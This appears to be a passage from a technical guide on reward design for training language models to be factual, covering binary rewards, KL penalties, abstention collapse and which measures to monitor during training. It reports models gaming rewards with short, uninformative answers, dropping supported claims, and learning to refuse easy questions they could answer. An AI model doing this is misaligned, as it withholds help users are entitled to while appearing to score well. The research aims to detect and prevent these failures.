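*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit than a graded one, because the model gets no partial credit for changes of style. Its method, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), retrieves web pages relevant to a question and asks a language model whether they contradict anything in the answer. The answer gets a reward of 0 if they do and 1 if they don't. Claims that the pages don't mention pass, so this test is more lenient than one that requires the pages to support each claim.

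After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong. On PopQA, which asks short questions about lesser-known subjects, the model learned to decline 55% of the time. The published rates imply that right answers fell from about 20 to 18 per 100 questions, and wrong ones from 71 to 27. A graded reward based on the share of supported claims lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2, while Binary RAR left it almost unchanged at 53.9.

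These results depended on the KL penalty. In one comparison, a penalty weight of 0.001 was too weak, and the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The penalty helps because it keeps the model close to the starting model, which already writes informative answers.

Luo and colleagues later tested both kinds of reward using their score that combines an answer's accuracy with its number of supported claims. Llama 3.1 8B improved with each reward, but three Qwen3 models changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.7.

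An all-or-nothing reward is riskier when the model is given a source. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B without a KL penalty. An answer earned 1 only if every claim was supported, and lost up to 0.2 for containing little information. A bare answer that is certainly correct still earns 0.8, so a more informative answer is worth attempting only if it has more than an 80% chance of being free of errors.

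The published averages give these numbers of claims per answer:

| Task | Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a document | Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Answering from a document | MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Biographies from memory | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Biographies from memory | MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |

In the biographies, the models mostly dropped false claims, as in the Binary RAR experiment. When they had a document, most of the claims they dropped were supported. In summarisation, this kind of caution removes much more good information than bad.

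Qwen3-4B also learned to decline about 30% of the biographies. The share of its biographies marked fully correct rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals count as correct, so they may account for most of the 44%.

The researchers tried two stronger ways to keep answers informative. The first gave a bonus when a language model rated an answer as more informative than the original model's. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge model chose the shorter ones anyway. The second gave a reward that increased with the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer but led to the lowest accuracy of all the versions on all three tests. It rewarded false claims as well as true ones, while the bonus in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does not reward false claims.

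### Declining too rarely or too often

Some training has the opposite effect and makes a model too willing to answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems with PPO. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and anything else, including declining to answer, received 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

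The researchers then used a language model to alter ordinary problems so that they were unanswerable, replaced 10% of the training problems with these, and rewarded the model being trained for declining them. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version left out "starting with 1". A model with ordinary training made up the missing information and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture replied that it did not know.

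With the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy was 85% on ordinary school problems and 50% on competition problems, compared with 90% and 57% after standard training. The model also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. But all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the study does not show whether the model would also decline factual questions it could answer.

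A model's habit of declining to answer may also depend on the prompt. Song and colleagues included an instruction in every question telling the model to say so if it did not know the answer. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with such an instruction in half its prompts. When they tested it without the instruction, it did not decline any of the unanswerable questions.

Penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to decline questions it could answer correctly. In theory, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is high enough. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Right answers earned 1, wrong answers lost points, and declining scored 0. Within ten training steps, the model's typical probability of answering easy questions fell from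 1.0 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got at least 94% right.

The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. With that signal in place, answering everything lost points on average, and training made the model less likely to answer any question instead of teaching it to tell hard questions from easy ones. Once the model declined almost everything, it hardly ever earned a point for a right answer, so it had little chance to relearn. The KL penalty also became weak at that point. The average reward rose towards 0 during the collapse, which could be mistaken for progress on a chart.

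Che and colleagues built this mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the model choose between answering and declining with its first token. Training with other questions or free-form refusals may go differently. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

GRPO's scaling can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight answers decline and score 0, and the eighth is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 point or 4, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the eighth answer were right, its advantage would be +2.6. A penalty of 4 is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 80% sure, but in groups like this, training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

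Adjusting the score for declining may not give fine control either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports training runs in which a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. When declining also lost 1, the models answered nearly everything. When declining lost 0.9, they answered a much smaller share of questions, and raising the score from there to as high as 0 made little further difference. Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence. Developers can then choose the confidence level below which the finished system declines.

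### What to monitor during training

The reward rose in most of these failures, so a team needs other measures, taken on the same test prompts before and during training.

| Measure | What to record | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per answer | Answers may be shorter because false claims have gone |
| Claims | Supported and unsupported claims per answer, counted separately | The model can add true claims that do not help answer the question |
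| Coverage | Share of the required points included, using a fixed checklist for each prompt | The model can mention every point and get some wrong |
| Copying | Share of words in long exact matches with the source | Copying also falls when the model declines more questions |
| Refusals | Share of questions declined, separately for answerable and unanswerable ones | The model can answer with empty sentences instead of declining |

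The number of supported claims is especially useful when the model has a source, because a drop means the model is leaving out information it could have used. When the model answers from memory, a drop in total claims is less worrying as long as the number of correct claims stays the same.

Some models changed within ten steps, so the team should measure often at the start and save early versions to return to. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a version's score fell by more than 10% on any of their general-ability tests. A similar limit for coverage would catch a model that is becoming too brief. If a version crosses it, the team can go back to the last good one and give coverage more weight or strengthen the KL penalty. It should then check refusals and copying again, since Pham and colleagues found that closing one shortcut can lead the model to another.
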